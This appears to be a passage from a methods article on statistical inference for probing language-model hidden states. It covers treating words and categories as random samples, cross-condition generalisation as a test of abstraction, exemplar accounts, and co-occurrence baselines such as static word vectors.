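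Ignoring this variation can have a large effect in real data. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) reanalysed brain scans of 111 people who looked at 20 faces and three simple shapes. The usual analysis allowed for differences between people but not between pictures. In that analysis, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded more to faces than to shapes (z = 26) and more to angry faces than to fearful ones (z = 3.3). Treating the pictures as a sample reduced these z-scores to 2.8 and 0.7, because the estimated responses became much less certain, though their size hardly changed.

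Treating the stimuli as a sample lowered the average z much more when there were few of them. In another task in the same project, each person received arithmetic problems from a pool of more than 7,000, and the average z fell by only 4%. In the language part of that task, nearly everyone heard the same six stories, and it fell by 45%.

Sentences in a study of hidden states have much the same role as participants in a human experiment. Adding more sentences makes the average for each word more precise but doesn't make the word list more representative.

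Westfall and colleagues also explain that a random effect is unnecessary when an experiment uses every possible item, such as all the single-digit numbers, because there are no others to generalise to. The same is true of the days of the week. Animals do need a random effect because a researcher could have chosen other animals, even if the choice was careful rather than random.

The same question arises for categories. He and colleagues tested most of WordNet's broad categories (35 of 45). A researcher who tests only ten familiar categories, such as animals and tools, can draw conclusions about those ten, but has to treat them as a sample to generalize to semantic categories as a whole.

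### Testing categories as a sample

Sign-flipping needs one number per category, and averaging each category's nine pairs won't do, because every pair would count towards two categories. The researcher can instead estimate how much each category contributes to its pairs. With K categories, let R be the sum of the advantages for all pairs that include a given category, and T the sum over all pairs. The category's contribution is

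c = (R − T / (K − 1)) / (K − 2)

For example, suppose the advantages are 5 for animals and tools, 7 for animals and vehicles, and 2 for tools and vehicles. Then T = 5 + 7 + 2 = 14. Animals have R = 5 + 7 = 12 and a contribution of 12 − 7 = 5. The same calculation gives 0 for tools and 2 for vehicles. The two contributions in each pair add up to that pair's advantage.

If categories had no advantage on average, and their contributions varied symmetrically around zero, a contribution of −5 would be as likely as +5. The test flips the signs of the contributions in every possible combination and counts how many totals are at least as high as the real total. Ten categories have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, including the original signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,024. With four categories it is 1/16, which is too high for the 5% level. The test is approximate because noise in a pair's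 score affects the contributions of both categories in the pair.

In the example where only animals hold together, the contributions are 10 for animals and 0 for the other nine categories. Half of the combinations give a total of +10 and half give −10, so p = 0.5. The t of 3.3 from the 45 pairs came from counting the animals category nine times.

Bootstrapping draws ten categories at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and computes the average advantage over all pairs of the drawn categories. The spread of this average over many draws estimates its standard error. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) uses the same approach for brain responses to sets of pictures. If a picture appears twice in a draw, they leave out its comparison with itself, and in their simulations the method then estimates the variation well. For categories,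 this means leaving out any pair of a category with itself, such as animals with animals. In the animals-only example, about 35% of draws contain no animals and have an average advantage of zero, so the data are consistent with an advantage of zero for categories in general.

A researcher can also bootstrap the words within each category, but the centroid used to predict a word then has to leave out every copy of that word. If "dog" is drawn twice and the centroid used to predict one copy includes the other, the error will be too small.

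If every word appears in the same set of sentence templates, the templates are another sample to generalise from. Schütt and colleagues show that resampling two such factors together counts the measurement noise three times. Their correction combines three bootstraps, here one over words, one over templates and one over both:

corrected variance = 2 × (V(words) + V(templates)) − V(both)

Aronow and colleagues offer a formula that needs no resampling. It takes the usual sum of squared deviations from the average and, for every two category pairs that share a category, adds twice the product of their deviations. In the animals-only example, this lowers t from 3.3 to 1.3. But in their simulations the formula became reliable at around 50 to 100 countries or other units, so it suits 50 categories better than ten.

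A mixed model estimates several kinds of variation together. For word i in the pair of categories c and k, a suitable model is

d(i, p) = μ + u(c) + u(k) + v(i) + e

Here μ is the average advantage in the population of categories, u is each category's contribution relative to that average, v is the word's contribution, and e is the remaining noise. Both u and v are random effects, so the uncertainty in μ reflects the variation between categories and between words. Standard software can have trouble with this model because every row of data belongs to two categories. Westfall and colleagues had a similar problem because each brain measurement reflected several pictures, so they used a more flexible Bayesian program.

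Some researchers enter the semantic and arbitrary scores into a statistical model separately instead of subtracting them first. The model then needs a random intercept for how easy each word is under any grouping and a random slope for how much the word's score improves under the semantic one. Barr and colleagues warn that leaving out the slope can produce a very high rate of false positives. In their invented example, people respond to one type of word 40 milliseconds faster on average, but for one participant the difference is 134 milliseconds. A model with only intercepts counts such differences as random noise in each response, so it overstates the certainty of its estimate as the number of responses grows.

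Small samples can make the full model impossible to fit. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals* reports a word experiment with 24 items per translation direction. The full set of random effects gave unstable estimates, so the researchers kept the random intercepts and dropped the random slopes. *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies* is a brain-imaging study that treats films as a random effect but includes only eight. Most associations were specific to one film, though a few brain regions showed consistent associations across films.

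A mixed model can't reliably estimate how much categories vary from only eight or ten of them, and adding more words or sentences doesn't fix this. Relabelling the words is still valid with so few categories, as long as the researcher makes claims only about the categories tested.

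## When does an advantage over arbitrary groups show abstraction?

An advantage over arbitrary groups is evidence of abstraction only if it carries over to words and conditions not used to train the probe. Separating the animals and tools in the probe's own training data is the weakest result, and classifying held-out words is a stronger one. The most demanding test also changes the conditions, for example by training the probe on English sentences and testing it on French ones, or training it on singular nouns and testing it on plurals. If the boundary between animals and tools still works, it does not depend on the language or on grammatical number.

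Neuroscientists developed the usual measures of carry-over to new conditions, and researchers now apply them to language models.

### A square of two shapes and two colours

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call a variable abstract if a linear decoder (another name for a linear probe) trained to read it under some conditions can also read it under new ones. They call the decoder's accuracy under the new conditions cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP).

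Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, explain the measure with a circle and a triangle, each of which can be red or blue. Suppose the four hidden states form a square:

| | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Blue | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

To measure CCGP for shape, a researcher trains a probe on only the red circle and the red triangle. The boundary falls halfway between them, where the second coordinate is 0.5. The researcher then applies the same boundary to the blue circle, whose second coordinate is 0, and the blue triangle, whose second coordinate is 1. The probe classifies both correctly, so CCGP is 100%. CCGP for colour is also 100% when the probe is trained on the circles and tested on the triangles.

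Suppose instead that the four hidden states have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, as unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly do. A probe trained on all four can still perfectly separate circles from triangles, or any other two groups the four are divided into. But a probe trained on only the red shapes has weights equal to the red triangle's vector minus the red circle's. Both blue shapes have a dot product of 0 with those weights, so they lie on the boundary. CCGP is therefore 50%, which means shape is not abstract even though it is fully decodable.

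The parallelism score measures the geometry directly. It is the cosine between the step from red circle to red triangle and the step from blue circle to blue triangle. On the square, both steps are (0, 1), so the score is 1. With the four vectors at right angles, it is 0. A probe can still work when the steps are not exactly parallel. If the blue triangle moves to (2, 1), the probe trained on red shapes still classifies it correctly, but the parallelism score falls to 0.71.

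With more conditions on each side, there are several ways to pair them, and Bernardi and colleagues report the highest score over all pairings. Taking the maximum raises the score even for random points, so the baseline has to use the maximum too.

Their recordings from two monkeys show that decoding accuracy can be high when CCGP is at chance. The monkeys responded to four images under two sets of rules, or contexts, which switched without warning. Shortly after an image appeared, a decoder trained on all conditions could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, but CCGP for context was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, just before the image appeared, decoding accuracy was also about 0.9, but CCGP was about 0.8.

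Fascianelli and colleagues found a similar difference between two monkeys that performed a task equally well. In one monkey, the current rule could be decoded while the cue was on screen, but the rule's CCGP was at chance, and the cue's shape had the highest CCGP. In the other monkey, the rule had the highest CCGP. The monkeys' reaction times also followed different patterns, which the researchers noticed only after seeing the neural results.

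### The other dichotomies as arbitrary groups

The monkeys' task had eight conditions, each a combination of context, correct action and reward. There are 35 ways to divide them into two sets of four, called balanced dichotomies, just as there were for the eight animal and tool words. Three of these dichotomies correspond to context, action and reward. Bernardi and colleagues scored all 35, so the other 32 served as arbitrary groups with the same conditions, group sizes and trials as those three.

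They also tried this on a small network where they knew which dichotomies should stand out. The network was trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as above 4 or not. A plain decoder could read all 35 dichotomies from the last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 0.96. Only the two trained dichotomies had a CCGP significantly different from that of randomly placed points.

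Some unnamed dichotomies partly overlap with a named one. As with the eight words, 16 of the other 34 exchange one condition from each side and 18 cut across it evenly. The overlap affects their scores even if the hidden states encode nothing but context. Suppose every condition in context 1 has the hidden state +1 and every condition in context 2 has −1. To measure CCGP, a researcher trains on three conditions from each side and tests on the remaining two, which can be done in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. A classifier that follows the majority in its training data then gives these averages:

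| Dichotomy | Number | Plain decoding | CCGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| One condition exchanged | 16 | 75% | 75% |
| Evenly mixed | 18 | about 50% | 25% |

Context alone can therefore produce a CCGP of 75% for an unnamed dichotomy, so that score is not evidence of another abstract variable. The 25% for the evenly mixed dichotomies is the same below-chance effect that crossed groups of animals and tools showed, and it doesn't mean that the hidden states encode those dichotomies in reverse.

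The average CCGP in the table is exactly 50%, as it would be for any hidden states. Each test trains a classifier on six conditions, three on each side of a dichotomy, and tests it on the remaining two, u on the positive side and v on the negative. Another dichotomy keeps the six training conditions on the same sides but swaps u and v. The trained classifier is the same for both, so every answer that is right in one test is wrong in the other, and the two accuracies add up to 100%. All 35 × 16 = 560 tests pair off in this way.

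The average of the other 34 dichotomies is therefore not an independent baseline for CCGP. Subtracting it from a named dichotomy's CCGP always gives 35/34 × (CCGP − 0.5), which adds no information to the CCGP score. The useful comparison is the named dichotomy's rank among all 35. Plain decoding accuracy is not constrained in this way and can rise for all 35 together, as it did in the digit network.

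### Language models that infer a hidden rule

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) adapted the monkeys' task to text and gave it to 11 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each session used four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq". The model had to answer "left" or "right" to each word, and a correct answer earned $25 or $5. Occasionally, the session switched without warning to another context that reversed every correct answer.

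After a switch, a model that learns each word separately has to relearn all four, while a model that infers the switch can change its answers to the other three after seeing the result for one. Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions per model and excluded those in which the model had not learned the task. They then looked at the first new word after the one that revealed the switch, and classed a session as showing inference if accuracy on these words was significantly above chance. Only 16.2% of the sessions met this criterion.

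For the geometry, they took hidden states from the middle layers just before each answer and kept only trials the model got right. Context, response and outcome gave eight conditions and again 35 dichotomies. A named dichotomy counted as significantly stronger in sessions with inference if it met three criteria:

- Its average score was higher than in sessions without inference.
- The score was above the 95th percentile of a null distribution. For CCGP and parallelism, the null shuffled the coordinates separately within each condition, which destroys any direction the conditions share.
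- The difference between sessions passed a permutation test, with a correction for testing 35 dichotomies.

Context met all three criteria. Its CCGP was 0.090 higher in sessions with inference (95% confidence interval 0.049 to 0.130), and its parallelism score was 0.081 higher. Plain decoding improved for context, response and outcome, but CCGP and parallelism rose together most clearly for context. Zeng and Wang conclude that inference is associated with a more abstract representation of context rather than a general gain in readability.

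Part of that contrast is arithmetic, since CCGP can't rise for all the dichotomies at once. It is still informative that CCGP rose for context in particular. But context also became easier to decode, and in the upper third of the layers its decoding accuracy rose more than its CCGP (0.180 against 0.155). This is weaker evidence for a separate change in geometry than the result from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, where decoding was high and CCGP was at chance.

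They also trained a probe to tell the contexts apart using two of the nonsense words, then tested it on the other two. Its accuracy was 0.850 in sessions with inference and 0.754 in the rest. This is closer to a test of held-out exemplars, because the words have no meanings that could link them. A probe could read the identity of the words across contexts almost perfectly in both kinds of session (0.994 and 0.992).

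Model size may account for some of these differences. Larger models showed inference much more often (a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of size), and context was also easier to decode in them. The permutation test shuffled the labels "inference" and "no inference" across all sessions, mixing small and large models. Shuffling within each model would remove this confound, as shuffling within frequency strata removes the confound of word frequency in word lists.

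Two interventions avoid the problem by comparing models with their own earlier versions. When Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models on other sequences from the task, the share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, CCGP for context rose from 0.591 to 0.666, and parallelism rose from 0.481 to 0.638. They also trained the models only to make the steps between conditions parallel, not to predict text, and inference then appeared in 43.2% of sessions. This training raised accuracy on the first new word by 0.206 when applied to the upper layers, but by only 0.048 when applied to the lower ones.

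The last intervention is better evidence that the geometry matters, but the training required the true context of every trial, so the models may have benefited from learning which trials belong together rather than from the parallel steps themselves. Applying the same training to three arbitrary dichotomies would help distinguish these explanations.

### Exemplars that pass for abstraction

Psychologists and linguists have long disagreed about how people learn categories. On the abstraction account, learners represent the category itself. On the exemplar account, they store individual examples and judge new cases by similarity to them. Under either account, learners can classify words they have never encountered.

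A learner that only stores examples could also pass the test on the square. Suppose it has stored the red circle and the red triangle, and gives each new shape the label of the nearer one. The blue circle is 1 unit from the red circle and 1.41 from the red triangle, so the learner labels it a circle. With one stored example per class, this method produces the same boundary as the linear probe. High CCGP therefore shows how the hidden states are arranged, but not whether a model uses a category or compares new cases with old ones.

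In *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models* (2021), Kim and Smolensky tested whether BERT could work out the grammatical category of a new word. They took two unused tokens from its vocabulary and put each in a single training sentence, such as "A w1 needs two people" for a noun and "She w2 at the group" for a verb. They trained only the input vectors of these two tokens and froze the rest of the model. They then checked which token BERT assigned a higher probability in new sentences with a gap for a noun or a verb.

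BERT chose correctly 88.1% of the time for nouns against verbs, but only 67.3% for nouns against adverbs. Its accuracy on all six pairs of categories was above the 50% expected by chance. People can often infer a word's category from one sentence, whereas BERT needed an average of 51 passes through the same two sentences. Kim and Smolensky describe success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for abstraction, because BERT could have placed the new word next to one familiar noun and treated the two alike. They proposed checking whether a whole region of vectors, rather than a single point, gives similar results.

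Misra and Kim (2023) adapted this experiment in *Abstraction via exemplars?* and argued that the two accounts need not conflict, because a model may arrive at abstractions by encoding exemplars.

### Which comes first in training?

If the accounts differ in what a model learns first, we might be able to distinguish them by looking at its training history. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) studied 450 copies of GPT-2 small saved during its training. They used four classes of verbs, including 35 verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", and 36 verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". They recorded the model's probabilities for the next word after phrases such as "gave away free burritos to the", and averaged them for each verb.

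They compared verbs by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The model had begun to learn a class when verbs in that class were significantly closer to one another than to verbs of the other class. It had begun to learn individual verbs when divergence within a class started to rise. Class differences appeared 50 training steps before individual ones for giving and motion, and at the same time as individual ones for the other two classes.

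Jian and Manning also built a baseline that only counted which words occurred near each verb. In this baseline, individual differences came first. They concluded that GPT-2 favours abstraction.

In *Exemplars in Disguise* (August 2026), Houghton and Kapatsinski showed that learners without any abstraction can produce the same order, with class differences appearing before individual differences. Their simulated learners estimate each verb's next-word probabilities from that verb's data alone. One learner starts with equal probabilities for all words and moves smoothly towards the verb's true probabilities. Class differences came first in 85% of its 5,400 runs, and individual differences came first in 12%.

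Their other learner counts words as it meets them, but starts with k imaginary observations of every word. After n real observations and with a vocabulary of V words, its estimate for word t is

P(t) = (count(t) + k) / (n + kV)

The simulated vocabulary had 1,000 words. With k = 0.01, a single observation raises a word's estimated probability from 0.1% to about 9%, so chance differences between verbs show up immediately. With k = 1, the same observation raises it only to 0.2%. Changing k was enough to reverse the order:

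| k | Class first | Individual verbs first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% |

The remaining runs were ties or never met the criteria.

The two criteria explain much of this result. The class criterion depends only on which divergences are larger, while the individual-verb criterion in the simulations requires an average divergence above 0.01. Suppose that early in training the divergence is 0.004 between verbs of the same class and 0.006 between verbs of different classes. The class criterion can already be met, but the individual-verb criterion can't, even though the verbs within each class differ.

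The simulations show that the order in which the differences appear is poor evidence either way, but because they used invented verbs, they don't show that GPT-2 memorises. Jian and Manning's counting baseline is also inconclusive, because it used only one value of k. Houghton and Kapatsinski question whether the two kinds of knowledge can be separated in a neural network. Learning what usually follows "give" includes learning much of what "give" has in common with "sell".

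### Class and word in the same hidden state

Next-word probabilities reveal only indirectly how a model stores this information. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, therefore examined the hidden states of six models in October 2026. They chose 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and averaged each word's hidden states separately for its noun and verb uses. They then split each average into four parts:

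M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is shared by both uses of word i, and β(c) is shared by all words used in class c. The interaction γ(i, c) is whatever remains, such as something particular to "walk" as a verb.

Suppose each hidden state is a single number, and "walk" is 5 as a noun and 9 as a verb, while "plan" is 1 as a noun and 3 as a verb. The overall average is 4.5. "Walk" averages 7, so its word part is 2.5. Verbs average 6, so their class part is 1.5. For "walk" as a verb, the average and the two parts add up to 4.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 8.5. The actual value is 9, so the interaction is 0.5.

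In the six models, the word part was by far the largest, as the shares of squared length in the final layer show:

| Contrast | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 66–85% | 4–8% | 10–24% |
| Subject or object | 83–90% | 5–10% | 5–9% |

The second row uses 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. The class direction contained less than 1% of the word part, so class and word are nearly separate in the models. But the interaction overlapped with both far more than a random direction would.

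This decomposition is closely related to the square. With words in place of colours and classes in place of shapes, the step from noun to verb is the same for every word only when the interaction is zero. If the word-specific parts of the steps point in unrelated directions, the average cosine between two words' steps is roughly the class share divided by the sum of the class and interaction shares. The midpoints of the ranges give about 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.17) = 0.26 for nouns and verbs, and about 0.5 for subjects and objects. Carry-over can still be good when the steps have this little in common, because a probe trained on many words averages out much of what is peculiar to each. In Zeng and Wang's test on held-out nonsense words, context had an accuracy of 0.850 but a parallelism score of only 0.495.

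Houghton and colleagues then removed the class direction and trained a separate probe for each word on the remaining representation. In the largest model of each family, these probes distinguished noun uses from verb uses with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.94, and subjects from objects with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.84. With labels shuffled within each word, accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.52. The models therefore also encode class in ways that differ from word to word. Each probe was trained and tested on the same word, so these results cover only known members and don't test carry-over to new ones.

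A word-specific part doesn't prove that a model has memorised exceptions, either. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which had no interaction between words and classes. Networks with a nonlinear layer sometimes developed a small interaction anyway, which the researchers' test detected in 45% of runs against an expected 5%. Hidden states contain both a direction common to the whole class and class information particular to each word, so the evidence from them fits neither account in its pure form.

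### What an abstraction test should hold out

A researcher comparing animals and tools needs to hold out words and conditions together. If a probe learns from "horse" in statements and is tested on "horse" in questions, arbitrary groups could also score close to 100%, as they could when only the sentences were new. If the test changes the words but not the conditions, the probe's boundary may depend on something peculiar to statements.

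Closely related words raise the problem of exemplars again. The probe may classify "sheep" correctly only because "goat" is in the training data, so a stricter test holds out whole subcategories. The animals could be mammals, birds, fish and insects, and the tools could be hand tools, kitchen tools, garden tools and measuring instruments. The probe trains on three animal and three tool subcategories in statements, then classifies the remaining subcategory of each in questions. Repeating this for all 16 held-out pairs, and with statements and questions exchanged, gives an average CCGP for animals against tools.

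The eight subcategories again have 35 balanced dichotomies, and the researcher scores them all in the same way. Dichotomies that swap one animal subcategory with one tool subcategory will probably score above 50%, so the researcher should report whether animals against tools ranks first and by how much. Ranking first gives p = 1/35 if the subcategories are matched on frequency and other surface properties. The researcher should also run the same tests on a nearest-exemplar classifier. If it does as well as the probe, similarity to stored words is enough to explain the carry-over.

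If the division between animals and tools clearly outperforms the arbitrary ones, it is abstract in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, for these subcategories and these two kinds of sentence. This describes only how the hidden states are arranged, and a model could have reached that arrangement through exemplars.

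## Can word statistics alone produce the advantage?

Shuffling words between groups breaks up both their shared meanings and the patterns of use that go with those meanings. People write about feeding and breeding horses, dogs, cows and sheep, and often mention several of them together. Four arbitrary nouns rarely have that much in common, even if they match the animals in frequency and length. A model that recorded only which words tend to occur near each other would group the animals more tightly than the arbitrary nouns. This would produce a real semantic advantage without showing that the model encodes anything about animals beyond those patterns.

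### How co-occurrence can produce a hierarchy

In May 2026, Nava and Wyart worked out in detail how this could happen. They assume that words close together in WordNet also occur near each other more often. To check this, they counted how often pairs of nouns appeared within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. Write P(i, j) for the probability of the pair, and P(i) and P(j) for those of the separate words. Their measure of co-occurrence is

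M(i, j) = 2 × (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

M is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they do so three times as often. It can't exceed 2. On average, it fell roughly exponentially with d, the number of links between the words in a simplified WordNet tree:

M ≈ 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

At one link, M is about 0.57, which corresponds to 1.8 times the chance rate. The rate falls to about 1.2 times chance at two links and is barely above chance at four.

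These numbers matter because word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, roughly makes the dot product of two word vectors equal to their M. Take "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", with the first two under "plant" and the last two under "animal". According to the curve, each word has a dot product of 1.967 with itself, 0.166 with its sibling and 0.014 with the words in the other branch. The variation along two possible contrasts is then

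plants against animals: 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.11

bird against fish: 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80

The vectors vary more between plants and animals than between birds and fish. Principal components are the directions in which a set of vectors varies, ordered from most variation to least, so they separate the broad branches before the finer ones. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds in any perfectly regular tree if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. The model needs no special mechanism for hierarchies to produce this order.

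They tested the prediction on trees of 15 words, with two branches below every word except those at the bottom. They used 21 root words, such as "organism", with up to 5,000 trees for each. The score compares the leading k components predicted by the curve with those of the actual vectors. Identical components score 1, and random ones score k/15 on average, or 0.2 for the leading three. Both the vectors built from Wikipedia counts and Gemma-2B's output vectors scored well above the shuffled baselines.

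The researchers used two kinds of shuffle. The global shuffle exchanges vectors among all 11,735 words in the study, so the position of "bird" might receive the vector for "mortgage". Real trees could beat this baseline merely because their words share a topic. The within-tree shuffle only rearranges a tree's own 15 vectors, so "bird" might trade places with "flower". This preserves every similarity between the vectors but not their arrangement in the tree. The real arrangement beat this stricter baseline too. With seven-word trees, which allowed 144 roots, it did so for most roots but not all.

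Neither shuffle can separate co-occurrence from meaning, because moving a word to the wrong branch disrupts both. The best evidence for co-occurrence as the explanation is that vectors built directly from co-occurrence counts show the same pattern as Gemma's. Gemma's match with the curve is weaker evidence because the curve is calculated from WordNet distance. A model that had learned the hierarchy from dictionary definitions might match it equally well. Nava and Wyart's reproduction of Park and colleagues' right angles is weaker evidence for the same reason, since it used vectors calculated from the curve.

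The account also fits hidden states less well than output vectors. When Nava and Wyart gave Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B single words without a sentence, the match in the middle layer was much weaker, though still above both baselines.

Language models learn by predicting each word from everything before it, not from pair counts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extend the argument to this kind of training. They start from a table with a row for every word and a column for every context, and enter 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 if it never does. After subtracting each column's average, they break the table down into its main factors. Their theory predicts that a fully trained model arranges its word vectors along these factors and learns the largest ones first. In a toy set of sentences such as "The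 organism that grows roots is…", the largest factor separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals.

The theory assumes that each context can have any vector and that there are at least as many dimensions as words, whereas Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions. The theory also shows how broad the term "word statistics" can be. A complete record of which words follow which contexts contains everything a model could learn from text, so finding that the hidden states reflect it tells us little. Researchers can test whether much simpler statistics would give the same advantage.

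### Simpler representations, same test

The most direct test is to replace the hidden states with static word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. Barenholtz (2026) did this for four published findings in *World Properties without World Models*, using three standard sets of vectors with 300 numbers per word. The paper represented each name or sentence as the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order.

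Two of the tests used data from Gurnee and Tegmark's 2024 study of Llama-2. Static vectors predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and the death years of historical figures with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Llama-2's hidden states reached 0.88 to 0.91. Static vectors also distinguished sentences about pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger", from sentences about fear and other unpleasant or neutral states. They scored 0.85 to 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5. On stories that conveyed one of twelve emotions without naming it, they scored 0.84 to 0.88.

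Llama-2's lead on places and dates came mostly from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Every method ordered the items within a country or century poorly. Part of the lead also came from identifying which place or person a name referred to. Barenholtz used static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, one per place or person, and these vectors matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death.

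A study of animals and tools can use the same control by running the paired test on static vectors, with identical words and re-splits. Suppose a probe on hidden states scores 96% on held-out animals and tools and 50% on arbitrary groups, while a probe on static vectors scores 93% and 50%. The advantage is 46 points for hidden states and 43 for static vectors, so fixed word associations could explain all but three points of it.

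Equal scores wouldn't prove that the model has learned only word associations, because the test may be too easy to reveal a difference. A higher score for the hidden states might only reflect the limits of static vectors, which give "sharp" the same numbers in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit" and are trained on far less text than a language model. Barenholtz therefore treats the static vectors' scores as a lower bound on what word associations can achieve.

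Text-only baselines are simpler still. The October 2026 study *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses character n-grams, which are runs of three to five letters, such as "hor", "ors" and "rse" in "horse". The study's main probes predict five properties of a person's conduct in a short story, such as whether the person acted intentionally or could have prevented the harm. The baseline uses only the story's letter runs, with rare ones weighted more heavily, and has the same classifier and train-test splits as the probes.

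Probes on all five models beat shuffled labels. Probes on the three largest, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, also beat the n-grams at most layers. The paper doesn't report this result for the two smallest. If shuffled labels had been the only comparison, the evidence for all five models would have looked equally good.

The n-grams were at a disadvantage, though. They came from the story alone, whereas the main hidden states came from when the model gave its verdict, after writing out its reasoning. If the model had just written that someone acted on purpose, its hidden state could reflect those words. The researchers also probed hidden states from the end of the prompt, which avoid this imbalance.

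For lists of single words, n-grams mainly capture spelling. Many tool names end in "-er", such as "hammer", "screwdriver" and "grinder", so a classifier could beat chance on tools without any information about what they are for. But spelling doesn't show that "mare" and "stallion" are related, so beating this baseline does not rule out word associations as an explanation.

An untrained copy of the model tests whether the prompts or the tokens could produce the advantage without any learning. Even with random weights, it splits words into the same tokens and mixes in information from neighbouring words. If the animals appear in sentences about eating and the tools in sentences about workshops, the two groups will therefore have somewhat different hidden states. A high score for the untrained copy suggests that the prompts or the tokens contribute to the advantage. A low score doesn't show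 whether the trained model's advantage comes from meaning or co-occurrence, because the untrained copy has learned neither.

### Arbitrary groups with the same co-occurrence

A researcher could also make the comparison stricter by averaging M over all pairs of animal words, then searching for groups of other words with about the same average. The words in each group will usually share a theme, as "saddle", "stable", "jockey" and "racecourse" do. If the animal words still have an advantage over these groups, direct co-occurrence can't be the whole explanation.

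The two influences can also compete within one word list. Take four animals and a piece of equipment that often appears with each: horse and saddle, dog and leash, fish and hook, mouse and trap. Of the 35 ways to divide these eight words into two groups of four, one puts all the animals together and three keep every pair together. A model that follows direct co-occurrence should favour those three divisions, while one that groups words by kind should favour the division into animals and equipment.

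But words can share contexts without appearing together. "Horse" and "mule" both fit after "she saddled the", even in texts that mention only one of them. Matching on M does not remove this similarity. A stricter match would compare how often each word co-occurs with every word in the vocabulary, but suitable words would then be scarce, since nearly everything people feed, breed and take to the vet is an animal. As with word frequency, the more closely the confound follows the category, the less the matched comparison can show. In the extreme case, a model trained only on text could not distinguish words that occurred in exactly the same contexts, whatever they meant.

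### Keeping the meaning and changing the form

Researchers can also change the words and keep the meaning, instead of matching the statistics. In *Meaning Contracts* (October 2026), Godoy Ortiz wrote sentences for 40 properties, such as being hot, in English, German, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. The properties came from ten domains, so "hot" had neighbours such as "warm" and "cold". Each property had six sentences per language, for a total of 1,200. Two of the six were close translations across languages, and four were worded freely.

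In the strictest test, all pairs of sentences about the same property had to be closer on average than pairs about neighbouring properties, which in turn had to be closer than pairs from different domains. Here, similarity in meaning and similarity in form predict opposite results. For example, a German and a Chinese sentence about heat, which share no words, must be closer than two German sentences about heat and cold.

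Measured by cosine similarity, the original hidden states passed at only two layers of Gemma 4 E4B and at no layer of the other three models. Sentences grouped mainly by language. Godoy Ortiz then removed the directions in which the hidden states varied most, five in three of the models and eight in Pythia. In a second test, halfway through each network, a sentence in one language was matched to the nearest of 40 candidates in another. Guessing would find the right property 2.5% of the time.

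| Model | Right property found, original (%) | Right property found, directions removed (%) | Layers in the right order, directions removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 17.5 | 40.1 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.5 | 60.8 | 59 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 34.6 | 72.6 | 76 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.0 | 33.0 | 19 |

Whether the same hidden states group sentences by meaning depends just as much on the choice of distance. Mahalanobis distance divides the difference along each direction by the typical variation in that direction. Suppose sentences from different domains lie 10 apart in a direction with a standard deviation of 10, and two wordings of the same idea lie 3 apart in a direction with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary distance puts the two wordings closer together (3 against 10), while Mahalanobis distance puts them further apart (3 against 1). Something similar happened in all four models,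 where close translations were nearest but freely worded sentences about the same property were further apart than sentences from different domains. When Godoy Ortiz estimated the variation from separate sentences, close translations remained nearest in all 92 checks, but the full ordering held in only 41.

The results across languages rule out shared spelling and near-copies as explanations, at least between English and Chinese, but not co-occurrence. Words for "hot" appear with words for fire, summer and soup in every language, so co-occurrence patterns are similar across languages, and translated texts in the training data could help a model match them.

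Using images changes the form of the input more radically. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to an image model trained without text. They trained only the connection between the two, using questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?" In the strictest condition, no training question named any of the 53 broader categories, such as "animal". The combined model still detected those categories in new images with above-chance accuracy. The link from koalas to animals must have come from the language model's training on text.

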